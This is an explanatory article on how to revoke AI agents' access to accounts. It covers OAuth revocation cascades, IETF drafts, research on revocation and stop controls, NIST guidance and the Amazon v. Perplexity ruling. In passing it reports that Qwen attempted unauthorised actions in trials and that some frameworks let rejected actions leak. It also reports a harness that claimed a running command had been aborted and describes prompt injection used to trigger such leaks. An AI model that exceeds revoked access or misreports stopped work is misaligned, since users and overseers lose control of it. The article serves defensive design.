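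To cascade a revocation, the provider needs a record of which token came from which, so that it can tell that the hotel agent's token descends from the travel agent's. It also needs a way to reach every server that accepts a derived token. Keycloak can do both for refresh tokens because one server issued the whole chain. If the hotel agent exchanges its token for a new one at another company, the mail provider may have no record of the new token, and it can't cancel a token that another company issued.

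The provider doesn't have to reach the other company if the derived access expires on its own. In *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026) describe how a program can get a signed grant from one company's server and exchange it for an access token at another's. They advise the second server not to issue a refresh token, because the program could then keep getting access tokens after the user's session at the first company had ended. Without a refresh token, the program has to reuse the grant while it lasts or ask the first company for another. In their examples, the grant and the access token each last 60 seconds. With those settings, the hotel agent would lose access within about two minutes after the first company stopped issuing grants.

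*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing heartbeat scheme, in which a parent agent has to keep proving that it is active. If the proofs stop, the agents below it lose their access after a limited time, provided the scheme's assumptions about timing and keys hold. The drawback is that sub-agents would presumably also lose access if their parent's network connection failed.

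### Two proposals for a standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, lets anyone submit a proposal as an Internet-Draft. A draft expires within six months unless its authors update it. Two drafts from 2026 deal directly with cascades, but no IETF working group has adopted either.

*OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026) proposes a revocation request that identifies an agent instead of a token. A number in the request sets how far the revocation goes. 0 covers only the named agent, and -1 also covers every agent below it. The request can also suspend an agent for a fixed time or remove some of its scopes. The server then reports what it did. In the draft's example, it revokes the named agent, three sub-agents and 15 tokens, with no failures.

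Maya would learn much more from a report like that than from the 2013 revocation standard, which returns only a success code. But Chen and Su don't explain how the server would find the sub-agents or reach other companies' servers, and their security section contains only "TBD". The draft expired on 29 October 2026, apparently without a second version.

*Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) gives a fuller design, in which a delegation server acts as a credential broker for the agents. When an agent passes on access, the server checks that the new permissions are narrower than the old ones and signs a receipt linking the new token to its parent. If the user revokes a token, the server must stop accepting it within one second and all tokens derived from it within five seconds.

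These deadlines are requirements rather than measured results, but they seem achievable because all the agents' requests go through the delegation server, which mainly has to update its own records. Sweeney also plans to let services accept tokens directly from agents. The five-second deadline would probably be much harder to meet in that case, because the server would have to notify each service.

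The signed receipts also protect the record of which agent gave access to which. Sweeney cites a warning sent to the IETF's OAuth mailing list in February 2026 about a weakness in token exchange. A compromised agent could submit a subject token from one delegation with an actor token from another. The server might accept both as valid and sign a token describing a chain of delegation that never happened. Cascading revocation based on that record could cut off the wrong agents and miss the one that should lose access.

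Sweeney's draft expires on 29 January 2027. Sweeney counts several dozen competing individual drafts on agent identity or delegation. The IETF's OAuth group adopted a new charter in June 2026 that explicitly covers agents acting for users, so one of these ideas may eventually become a standard.

### Tokens that an agent can narrow by itself

Some token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let the holder add restrictions without contacting the server that issued the token. The travel agent could take its own token, add "read only, until 6 pm" and give the result to the hotel agent. The cryptography stops the hotel agent from removing the restrictions. An agent can therefore quickly give a sub-agent very limited access, even when the authorization server is slow or unavailable.

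Handing over a token this way makes cascading revocation harder because the mail provider takes no part in the handover and has no record of the hotel agent. The hotel agent may already have made a narrower copy for a third agent. The mail service can still refuse the original and all the copies if it checks where each token came from against an up-to-date list of cancelled tokens. But these formats are appealing partly because a service can verify a token without asking anyone, and a service that does so will accept the copies until they expire. Cancelling only the hotel agent's copy is harder still, because the provider first has to find out that it exists.

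Sweeney chose to involve the server in every handover in return for faster revocation. The server can also count calls. One of the draft's example tokens allows at most ten, which limits the damage if a revocation comes late. Services that verify tokens separately would have to share a running total to enforce the same limit.

### A sub-agent that works for two people

A cascade can also remove too much. Suppose Ben's travel agent has given the same hotel agent access to his mailbox. If Maya revokes her travel agent's access and the cascade disables every agent below it, Ben's bookings stop too. The hotel agent should lose access to Maya's mail but keep access to Ben's.

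Leaving the hotel agent's access unchanged would also be wrong, because the agent could keep using Maya's permission while working for Ben. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes this as laundering one person's authority through a shared agent. In the paper's design, the system records which approvals would be enough for each piece of continuing work and which of them the work currently relies on.

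Maya and Ben might share a holiday calendar that either of them can open to an agent. If the hotel agent is using the calendar with Maya's approval and she withdraws it, the agent may continue only if the system switches it to Ben's approval in a single recorded step. Only Maya can approve access to her mailbox, so the agent has to stop working there. Work that needs approval from both of them, such as a payment from a joint account, also stops.

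### Removing one link

*VERA* gives an exact rule for cases like the shared calendar, where one person's approval is enough. It treats the delegations of a permission as a network. An agent has the permission if at least one unbroken chain of delegations leads to it from someone entitled to grant it. The set of agents with such a chain in network G is reach(G). If someone withdraws a single link e, the agents that should lose the permission are

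T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

where the backslash means "without". The set contains the agents that had a chain before the withdrawal and have none afterwards.

Suppose Maya's and Ben's travel agents have both given the hotel agent access to the calendar, and the hotel agent has passed that access on to a reminder agent. If Maya's travel agent withdraws the access it gave, the hotel and reminder agents should both keep theirs, because Ben's travel agent still grants it. A server that revokes the hotel agent's access and everything passed on from it would wrongly cut off both. If only Maya's travel agent had given access, both should lose it. But a server that handles only its own company's agents would leave the reminder agent with access if another company runs that agent.

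If Maya and Ben withdraw their links together, the hotel agent no longer has any authority. But a server that checks each withdrawal separately against the original network will revoke nobody, because each check still includes the other link. In *VERA*'s tests on random networks, this method missed at least one agent in about 21% of 39,991 cases. The server can avoid the mistake by removing both links before it looks for agents without a chain, or by updating the network after each withdrawal.

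VERA also lets a service check a revocation without asking a central server. Each delegation carries a signature from the organisation that gave it. The organisation running the receiving agent signs a complete list of the delegations that agent has accepted. Proving that an agent has lost its access requires accounting for every delegation on the list, so nobody can hide one that is still valid.

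The researchers tested this with 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building systems of several agents, and ran each one 20 times. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had received access from more than one other agent. They then compared different rules on 1,960 simulated withdrawals:

| What the rule revokes | Correct withdrawals | Its usual mistake |
|---|---|---|
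| Everything below the link | 35.7% | Cuts off agents that someone else still authorises |
| Everything below the link, within one organisation | 49.0% | Misses agents at other organisations |
| Only agents with no chain left (VERA) | 100% | None |

VERA scored perfectly because the researchers used its own formula to define the correct answer. The scores for the other two rules are more informative. In 320 of the withdrawals, the affected agent still had access from another parent, but revoking everything below the link cut it off every time. The security checks, a more independent test of VERA, rejected all 500 revocations from unauthorised signers and all 260 proofs that left out a delegation.

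Rechecking the whole network would give the same answers as VERA, but the service would need a complete copy of the network. VERA's proofs were about two thirds the size of that copy. For a network of 2,000 agents, checking a proof took just under half a second.

It is less clear how often real agents share sub-agents. The researchers extracted 47 graphs from the code of 28 LangGraph applications by other developers, and 31 of the graphs had a step with more than one parent. That suggests sharing is common, but a step in these graphs isn't necessarily an agent with access to someone's account.

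VERA identifies who should lose access, but it doesn't transmit the revocation. The paper suggests estimating the remaining exposure as v × (TTL + δ), where v is the agent's rate of requests, TTL is how long an old authorisation stays usable and δ is the delay in spreading the revocation. An agent making two requests a second, with a 60-second lifetime and a five-second delay, could make 130 more requests. VERA's formula for who should lose access also assumes that one chain is enough, so a payment that needs both Maya's and Ben's approval would need a different rule.

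### What an agent has to remember

A list of who has access now isn't enough to apply later revocations correctly. Choi and colleagues calculated that for N agents and one permission, a system without revocation needs about N bits, one for whether each agent has access, while a system that lets people revoke individual links and keeps the others needs about N² bits, one for each possible link. With ten agents, that's about 100 bits instead of 10. Limiting each agent to one parent would make storage grow more slowly, but the hotel agent could then no longer keep its calendar access through Ben.

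A hundred bits is trivial for a database. An AI model that manages sub-agents may rely on its own notes instead, and Choi and colleagues tested how well that works. They gave two open-weight models, Qwen and Gemma, histories of events such as grants and revocations in eight batches of eight. After each batch, the model rewrote its notes within a fixed length limit. The researchers then announced one more revocation and asked whether a particular agent could still act. The cases came in pairs with opposite answers, and a model had to get both right:

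| What the model could consult | Qwen, pairs correct | Gemma, pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | 57 of 96 | 61 of 96 |
| The full history | 90 of 96 | 86 of 96 |
| An exact record of the grants | 94 of 96 | 88 of 96 |

Gemma's notes failed a dependency check in all 32 pairs that involved a cascade. Notes could fail this check by keeping a sub-agent's grant after losing the parent's grant that supported it. Lack of space doesn't explain the poor notes, because the exact record would have fit within the length limit. In the cases about expiry, Gemma's notes passed the researchers' checks in 30 of 32 pairs, but it answered only 15 of those 30 correctly.

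The histories were artificial, and newer models may keep better notes. GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right in a related test when it could read the full history, but the researchers didn't test its note-taking.

In another experiment, Choi and colleagues put a program with the exact record between Qwen and the actions it proposed. In 128 trials without the program, Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions, and all of them took effect. In another 128 trials with the program, Qwen again attempted eight, but the program blocked them all, although Qwen's own judgements about who had access were no better.

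## What continues after access is revoked

Even when the mail provider cancels exactly the right permissions, the travel agent may keep getting answers to its requests for a while. Often one server cancels the token and another accepts the agent's requests, and the cancellation may not reach the second server before the token expires. Some of the agent's work may also continue without a token.

### How long a cancelled token works

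A self-contained access token carries everything a service needs to know, including whom the token is for, what it allows and when it expires, and the authorization server signs it digitally. The service checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server, so it can't detect that someone has cancelled the token. Other access tokens are just random strings that the service has to look up in the authorization server's records, where a cancellation appears at once.

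Suppose the travel agent gets a 60-minute self-contained token at noon and Maya revokes its access at 12:12. The authorization server stops renewing the token, but the mail service keeps accepting it for another 48 minutes, until 1:00. At 30 requests a minute, the agent can make 1,440 more requests. A five-minute token would allow at most 150. If the mail service instead checks tokens with the authorization server but reuses each answer for a minute, the agent can make at most 30 more requests.

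Faster revocation means more traffic to the authorization server. These figures are for one agent that sends 30 requests a minute, day and night:

| How the mail service checks | Longest delay after revocation | Most requests in that time | Renewals or lookups per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained token, 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 1,800 | 24 |
| Self-contained token, 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 150 | 288 |
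| Lookup, with answers reused for a minute | 1 minute | 30 | 1,440 |
| Lookup for every request | Almost none | Almost none | 43,200 |

An agent that has gone wrong may send more than 30 requests a minute. At 1,000 a minute, it could send 48,000 in Maya's 48 minutes unless the mail provider limits the rate.

Short lifetimes also make agents depend more on the authorization server. If it fails for ten minutes, every agent with a five-minute token stops, including the sorting agent, while about five in six agents with hour-long tokens keep working. If the mail service looks up the token on every request, all the agents stop immediately, unless the service accepts tokens it hasn't checked. The lookup also delays each request and lets whoever runs the authorization server see when and where every token is used.

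NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), draft guidance for US federal agencies and their cloud providers, describes central lookups as typically the more secure of the two designs, because the provider can revoke a session when it needs to. But it adds that people have historically found them less practical for large decentralised systems, and that they don't typically work between organisations.

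Many services therefore use both. The authorization server looks up the refresh token each time the agent renews, then issues a self-contained, short-lived access token. According to the draft, this lets a provider stop issuing new access tokens without the overhead of making every access token revocable.

### Shortening the delay

The standard way to look up a token is token introspection. The mail service sends the token to the authorization server, which replies whether the token is active, often with details such as its scope and expiry time. A service can also introspect self-contained tokens, and it doesn't have to do so for every request. It might rely on the signature when an agent reads mail but introspect the token before an agent sends or deletes anything. The travel agent could then keep reading Maya's mail until one o'clock, but it couldn't answer the hotel.

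Under the Shared Signals Framework, one company sends another a signed message when something changes, without waiting to be asked. According to API Evangelist, these messages can report that someone has ended a session or changed a credential, that a device no longer meets the rules, or that an account has been broken into. The framework and two sets of messages for it became final specifications on 2 September 2025. They fill a gap in OAuth, which has no way to tell a service that the circumstances behind an hour-long token changed after forty minutes.

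A message can arrive within seconds, but only if both companies support the framework and have agreed to exchange messages. The receiving service also has to act on the message. To cut off only the travel agent, the service needs a message that identifies the agent's session or credential. A warning that Maya's account is at risk might lead it to log out everyone using the account, including Maya.

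Microsoft has a system of this kind for its own products, called continuous access evaluation (CAE). When an administrator disables an account, participating services can refuse its tokens before they expire. Microsoft's *Instant revocation of service principal bearer tokens with CAE*, updated in August 2026, describes how to do the same for service principals, the directory entries that software, including many agents, uses to sign in.

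Revocation may not take effect instantly. For user accounts, Microsoft has long documented a delay of up to 15 minutes before a revocation event reaches a service. An agent making 30 requests a minute could make 450 in that time, three times as many as it could make with a five-minute token and no revocation signal. A service that doesn't receive these events accepts the token until it expires.

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard request that a security team's software or an outside identity provider could send to an authorization server. The server would revoke all of a user's tokens and require the user to log in again before issuing new ones. This would help if Maya's whole account were at risk, but it would also stop her sorting agent. The draft expired on 29 August 2026.

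Most of these gaps come from what companies have or haven't agreed to do for each other. Writing about agents in general, the OpenID Foundation (2026) similarly lists weak revocation paths among failures of "trust governance", alongside keys that people register by hand and improvised lists of approved programs. It distinguishes these failures from faults in token formats or encryption.

### The guidance NIST published in September 2026

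NIST (2026) released the final version of its guidance, written with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), on 15 September. The guidance aims to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers. *Protecting Online Identity, Access Tokens* (gHale, 2026) reports that it responds to an executive order and is mainly for federal agencies and the cloud companies that serve them, though one of the guidance's authors recommends it to anyone who manages access with tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists token lifetimes, revocation, session management and the reuse of stolen tokens among the subjects the guidance covers. It is mainly about signed tokens, so it deals largely with the self-contained kind.

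The December 2025 draft recommends that access tokens generally last no more than an hour, or less where the risk is higher, and that cloud providers let customers set the lifetime. NIST also acknowledges in the draft that self-contained tokens can't always be revoked everywhere immediately. One compromised login is often linked to many valid access tokens, and NIST calls cutting off all of them "extremely complicated if not technically impossible".

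The draft therefore focuses on what a provider can control. A provider must be able to end sessions when it suspects a compromise. It must also refuse refresh tokens connected with that compromise until the user has logged in again, pass a revocation on to connected systems, and tell customers how revocation works and how far it reaches. Maya would benefit from the same information, but the guidance doesn't require a consumer mail provider to give it to her.

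Revoking individual tokens doesn't help if a thief can make new ones. The draft and the news reports describe an attack in which foreign actors used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. The remedy is to withdraw the key, but this invalidates every legitimate token signed with it too. Withdrawal can also be slow, because an application may keep using its stored copy of an old key, as Wes (2026) points out in *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency*.

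Wes argues that security teams should measure the time from the revocation command to the last request that any important system accepts. A green tick beside "token revoked" shows only that the command was issued. This measurement requires logs from every service that accepts the token, which a company can ask for in a contract. Maya probably doesn't have these logs, but her sent folder may show whether the agent wrote to anyone after 12:12.

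### Limits on the number of uses

A provider can also limit how many times a token works. The draft suggests that agencies and cloud providers consider single-use tokens for high-risk applications. If a token has n uses left, the agent sends r requests a minute, and the revocation takes d minutes to take effect, the agent can make at most

min(n, r × d)

more requests. With three uses left, the travel agent could make three requests in its 48 minutes instead of 1,440.

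However, the shared count that such a limit needs brings back much of the cost that self-contained tokens avoid.

If the connection fails just after the agent sends a message, the reply may be lost. The agent then has no confirmation that the message went out, and it can't retry with the same single-use token. The service can avoid this problem by recognising a repeated request and returning the original reply.

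A use limit, which caps the number of requests an agent can make, works well for payments and bookings, where requiring a fresh approval for each action is reasonable. It works badly for the sorting agent, which makes thousands of small requests. It also doesn't restrict what each request can do, and a single request may delete a thousand messages.

### Work the service has already accepted

A service normally checks a token when a request arrives, but the requested work may continue long afterward. If the travel agent asks for an export of Maya's mailbox at 12:11, the export may finish an hour later. The mail provider may still send a reply that the agent scheduled for tomorrow morning. A hotel that is holding a room may charge Maya's card when the free cancellation period ends. Faster token checks don't stop any of these actions, because none of them needs the agent to present a token again.

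Zhu and Wang call anything that can preserve or use authority in this way a carrier. Carriers include queued messages, timers, reservations, retries and webhooks (automatic messages from one service to another). Revoking access can stop a carrier's action only if it happens before the last decision that could prevent that action. If the mail provider makes that decision when it accepts the schedule, revoking the agent's access afterwards won't stop the message, but a provider that checks again just before sending can hold it back.

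The owner doesn't always want the provider to check again. Maya wants to stop the travel agent's reply to the hotel, but if she replaces an agent she still trusts, she may want its scheduled rent reminder to go out. To offer her the choice, the provider has to record which agent scheduled each item and show her the list. If it records only that "Maya" scheduled them, she has to go through the items one by one.

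### What the agent leaves behind

An agent may have made changes that remain in effect after its access is revoked. If it created a rule that forwards mail from hotels to an outside address, that rule belongs to Maya's account, and the mail provider will probably keep following it after she revokes the agent's grant. An extra password, a new delegate or a changed recovery address will probably remain too. The agent could only make changes that its credential allowed, so a narrow scope leaves Maya much less to check.

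Wes describes a recent CISA exercise in which a friendly team attacked two organisations to test their defences. Neither organisation had mature procedures for revoking access and refresh tokens. In one case, the team used a stolen refresh token to create a new credential for an application, and that credential still worked after the defenders' response, which had focused on the user. Because the credential belonged to the application, the defenders' measures could have worked as intended without revoking it.

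Someone cleaning up after an agent therefore has to look for what the agent created as well as the access it was given. Maya has to check her forwarding rules, delegates, extra passwords and recovery details, along with her list of connected apps. A provider could make this much easier by recording the grant or session used for each change. Without that record, she may have to judge each entry by its date and whether she recognises it.

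A provider may rely on a surviving session when a program asks for a new grant. If Maya revokes the travel agent's grant but the agent still has a session in her account, someone using that session might be able to approve another grant. She should end the session too, then check the list of connected apps again. Providers can reduce the risk by asking for the password or passkey before they record a new grant.

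Revoking an agent's access doesn't retrieve data it has already copied. The travel agent may have stored Maya's messages on its operator's servers, passed them to another agent or quoted them in an email. Some of those messages may contain credentials for other accounts, such as a booking reference that still lets anyone who has it cancel the trip after the agent loses access to her mail.

Copies of the agent's own credentials may remain in configuration files and logs, where NIST, writing about AI agents, warns that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected. Once Maya has revoked the token and the delay is over, a copy in a log is harmless, but a copy of her password remains a risk until she changes it.

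### A barrier at each service

In their paper on long-running agents, Zhu and Wang ask how anyone could establish that a withdrawn permission will have no further effects. In their counterexample, an agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with another company. The program in charge gets a successful reply to its cancellation request, revokes the agent's token and confirms that the agent's process has exited. All three observations are accurate, but the queue has already accepted the message, so a worker program elsewhere can still pick it up and turn the reservation into, say, a paid booking.

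Their remedy puts a barrier at every service that can still accept an effect. It works roughly like this:

1. A central ledger retires the current version of Maya's permission. From then on, nobody can issue or pass on new authority under that version. The ledger also fixes the list of services, queues and messages that the revocation has to cover.
2. Each service on the list installs a barrier, which refuses any later action that depends on the retired version.
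3. Each service accounts for the actions it accepted before its barrier was in place. These may go ahead, but each one needs a receipt.
4. The system matches every message in transit with a record that the receiving service accepted it, rejected it or let it expire.
5. If all the evidence is complete, the system issues a certificate that the retired permission can't cause any new action.

The third step is necessary because the services can't all install their barriers at the same instant. An action may reach the hotel after Maya has withdrawn her permission but before the hotel has installed its barrier. The fourth step is necessary because two services can both give accurate reports while work is still unfinished. One may report that it has nothing waiting to go out just before it sends a message, and the other may report that nothing has come in just before it receives that message.

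The certificate states that the permission is "quiescent". If the system finds live work, it reports "not quiescent", and if evidence is missing, it reports "indeterminate". It never treats a timeout as success. If a hotel chain offers only a login page and provides no information about pending bookings, Maya would get "indeterminate".

Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 17 constructed cases. The central comparison used a separate worker program that had already scheduled an action. In every condition, the test program sent the worker a cancellation and waited for the acknowledgement, and the worker then tried to carry out the action anyway. The action went through with cancellation alone, and also when the ledger had retired the permission but the service had no barrier. The service rejected the action when the barrier was in place.

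| What the case tested | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation alone | 2 | Late action accepted |
| Permission retired, but no barrier | 1 | Late action accepted, "not quiescent" |
| Permission retired and barrier installed | 2 | Late action rejected, "quiescent" |
| A restart, or a program with outdated records | 2 | Late action rejected, "quiescent" |
| Work moved to another valid permission | 1 | "Quiescent" |
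| Actions accepted before the barrier | 1 | Both recorded, "quiescent" |
| Work still open, or a message in transit | 2 | "Not quiescent" |
| A service that gives no evidence, or a missing barrier | 2 | "Indeterminate" |
| Conflicting retries, incomplete approval and invalid message records | 4 | Handled or rejected as intended |

All 17 outcomes were as expected. A separate checking program confirmed all 17 and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered to break the rules.

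The suite is good evidence that the barrier, not the timing of the cancellation, stopped the late action. It is much weaker evidence that the method would work on the web, because the researchers chose the cases and the expected outcomes, and the actions were entries in a local file. The tests involved no network requests, mail providers or hotels. The method also assumes that the list of services is complete and that each service reports honestly and can install a barrier. If those assumptions don't hold, a certificate could be wrong. Even a correct certificate doesn't undo what a service accepted earlier or delete what the agent copied.

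### Stop buttons that don't stop

The agent's own software can also keep working after someone presses Stop. This matters if Maya uses the agent's controls instead of the mail provider's, or if she is waiting for a revocation to take effect.

Some systems let an operator cancel running work but don't guarantee that all of it will stop. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls in several tools for building and connecting agents. A2A is a protocol that agents use to hand tasks to each other. Under it, an operator can ask another agent to cancel a task, "but success is not guaranteed", and there is no single command to cancel every task. In AutoGen, a Microsoft framework, cancelling a run stops some tools at once, while others finish what they are doing.

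The screen can also show that a command has stopped while it is still running. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a test of a harness, the program that runs a model's tools. In each of three attempts, the researchers interrupted a command that took 30 seconds. The harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command before completion, but the command kept running and finished its work.

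Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested such controls more systematically in six open-source frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Khan first set out what a user would reasonably expect:

- While the agent waits for approval, no action that needs approval takes place.
- An action that the user rejects never happens.
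- When a paused job resumes, no action happens twice.
- Once the user sees that a job has stopped or timed out, nothing more happens.

None of the six frameworks met all of these expectations. The tests used the smallest possible programs and no AI model, so that any failure had to come from the framework. Each action added a line to a log, which recorded when and how often the action happened. Khan decided what would count as a failure before running each test.

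The most widespread failure involved two actions in the same step. Suppose the travel agent asks Maya whether it may pay for a room and also prepares an email accepting the hotel's offer. The framework pauses the payment but lets the email go. By the time she clicks "Reject", the hotel already has her acceptance. This happened in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action. CrewAI only offers review afterwards, so the test didn't apply to it.

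The other failures varied more. In both versions of LangGraph, work done before a pause ran again when the job resumed. Tools running in a separate thread could finish after the user had seen a cancellation. One framework rejected time limits on tools it couldn't interrupt, which at least avoids implying that the limit would work. In another, the caller waited past the deadline and the action still completed.

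How often this would affect someone like Maya depends on how the model plans its work. Khan found that current models put an approval request and another action in the same step in up to 14% of cases, depending on the model and the task. When live models drove the unmodified frameworks, 215 of 1,200 runs (about 18%) leaked an action. Every run in which the model planned this way leaked. In more natural customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark, the models made changes one at a time and the problem did not appear. But an attacker could reliably trigger it with prompt injection, which means placing text where the agent will read it to make the agent follow an outsider's instructions. Khan also collected 13 public reports of repeated actions and failed cancellations, so those failures also occur outside the laboratory.

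Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that every action must pass through. It holds actions while the user decides, drops the rejected ones, detects repeats and blocks anything from a cancelled job. It prevented every failure Khan measured in the six frameworks while letting approved actions through. In the customer-service tasks, it added about a millisecond to each change. Like a credential broker, it works only if the agent has no other route to the service. Khan could enforce this for network traffic, but a malicious tool might still bypass SoundGate through shared files or another program on the same machine.

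## Who may withdraw an agent's access

Being able to revoke an agent's access is different from being entitled to revoke it. An intruder who logs in as Maya can open her settings page and disconnect the sorting agent, although he has no right to. Maya is entitled to remove the travel agent from her mail, but if it shares her session, the provider can't block the agent without blocking her too.

At least four parties may claim the right to end an agent's access:

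| Party | How it can end the access | Why it may be entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The service's settings, a new password or the agent's own controls | The agent acts for her, in her account |
| The agent's maker | Stopping the agent or giving up its tokens | The agent is its product, subject to its terms with the user |
| The service | Refusing the agent's requests, disabling its client or closing the account | It runs the computers and sets the terms of use |
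| An employer | Disabling the agent or the employee's account | The work account belongs to the company |

A user and her company's administrator don't always agree on whether to withdraw an agent's access. If Maya connects an AI travel agent to her work mailbox, the administrator can remove it over her objections because the company owns the mailbox. If the company installed the agent to handle everyone's bookings, Maya may have no right to disconnect it, even if her settings page lets her do so.

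A service has little reason to object when a user wants to remove an agent. The case is harder when the service wants to exclude the agent but keep the customer who chose it. Amazon has been trying to exclude Perplexity, the maker of the Comet browser, in this way since about the end of 2024.

### Amazon's attempt to exclude one agent

Amazon first asked Perplexity to stop using its agents on Amazon. Perplexity reportedly agreed, then started again when it released Comet (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Amazon next tried technical blocks and a letter demanding that Perplexity stop (Wilson Sonsini, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026), but neither kept Comet out.

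Amazon also wanted agents to identify themselves, as its Conditions of Use require. Comet could have done this by changing the label a browser sends with each request, but Perplexity declined. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) notes that the label would have let Amazon block the assistant.

That label also matters for revocation, because a service has to recognise an agent before it can let the customer revoke the agent's access and keep her own. Once the service can recognise the agent, it can also revoke that access against her wishes.

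In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity to stop its AI tool, Comet, from buying things on Amazon's site, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

On 9 March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies while the case continues. The judge thought the question close but found that Amazon would probably win. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the court's reasoning that Amazon hadn't authorised Perplexity and that a customer's permission can't replace the service's. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the appeals court paused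 the injunction on 17 March, the day it was due to start.

### Who "accesses" Amazon

On 4 August 2026, three judges of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, threw out the injunction. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The judges decided the appeal mainly on the word "accessed".

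They looked at which computers communicate with each other when a customer asks Comet's assistant to shop:

1. Comet runs on the customer's own computer. It requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for using the page.
4. The assistant carries them out in the browser, which sends any resulting request to Amazon.

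Ninth Circuit judges concluded that the customer accesses Amazon, with help from Perplexity's assistant. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges found the clearest account of this in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed for Perplexity with Mozilla and others, according to Rijo (2026) in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges wrote that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

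The judges also reasoned that because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a civil one, courts resolve real ambiguities in it against liability. If Perplexity had illegally accessed Amazon's computers, the customers who helped it might be criminals too, and the judges doubted that Congress had intended that. The California claim also failed. The state law defines access more broadly, but liability still depends on which person accessed the computer or caused the access.

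### The earlier Facebook case

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the same court decided in 2016. Power ran a site that gathered people's contacts from several social networks. Users let Power into their Facebook accounts, and it caused promotional messages to be sent to their friends. Facebook wrote to tell Power to stop and blocked its internet address. Power switched to other addresses and carried on.

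The 2016 opinion held that Power needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users, and that it broke the law by continuing after Facebook sent its letter. The judges compared Power to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and carries a shotgun into the bank. Once the bank has thrown him out, the friend's permission doesn't entitle him to return.

Under *Power Ventures*, a service could withdraw an outside company's legal permission by letter and leave the customer's account open. This selective revocation doesn't depend on recognising the agent's requests, but the Perplexity ruling makes it much less useful against agents that run on the customer's own computer.

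Ropes & Gray (2026) describes how the judges distinguished *Power Ventures* and a case about a browser extension:

| Case | What the software did | Whose computer contacted the service | Result under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) | Caused messages to go out on Facebook | Power's | Power was liable |
| *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022) | Collected data that Meta had already sent to the user | The user's | The court declined to treat this as access by BrandTotal |
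| *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026) | Navigated and shopped at the user's direction | The user's | Amazon was unlikely to prove access by Perplexity |

In 2016, the judges mostly discussed permission and assumed that Power was the one accessing Facebook. The 2026 judges could therefore reach a different result without overruling the 2016 opinion.

### How far the ruling reaches

The ruling is narrow, and the judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They were estimating Amazon's chances of winning on the evidence so far, so a trial could still end differently. They also left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, such as for a tort (a civil wrong like interfering with someone's property).

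For someone like Maya, the ruling fits an agent built into her own browser, and probably one working in a separate profile on her laptop. It fits a cloud browser less well, because the requests come from a computer that the agent's maker runs, as they did from Power's. It also fits less well when an agent logs in from its operator's servers with a stored password. Two agents doing the same shopping for her could therefore have different legal positions because of where their browsers run.

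In a footnote, the judges also said that the outcome "does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access" through its terms of service. Such terms can be powerful, and Ropes & Gray cites the case of hiQ, a company that copied public profiles from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit held that copying public data wasn't unauthorised access under the CFAA, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

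The customer agreed to Amazon's terms, so if she is also the one who "accesses" Amazon, Amazon may have a claim against her. In comments below McCarthy's post, law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users and whether Amazon could sue them. Suing a shopper for using an assistant seems unlikely, but suspending her account is an obvious contractual remedy. That would shut out the customer along with the agent, which Amazon had been trying to avoid.

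Goldman compares the case with one about a company that stored television recordings for its customers, where the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. That reasoning fits an AI agent less well, since the agent may take many actions that its user never thought about. Maya asked the travel agent to handle her bookings, but she didn't decide to accept the hotel's offer. Cooley notes that the result might be different if the agent had more autonomy or its maker had more control over it.

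### What Amazon did next

Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the three judges had applied the wrong standard of review and that their ruling shouldn't dominate an area with so little case law (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September and left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

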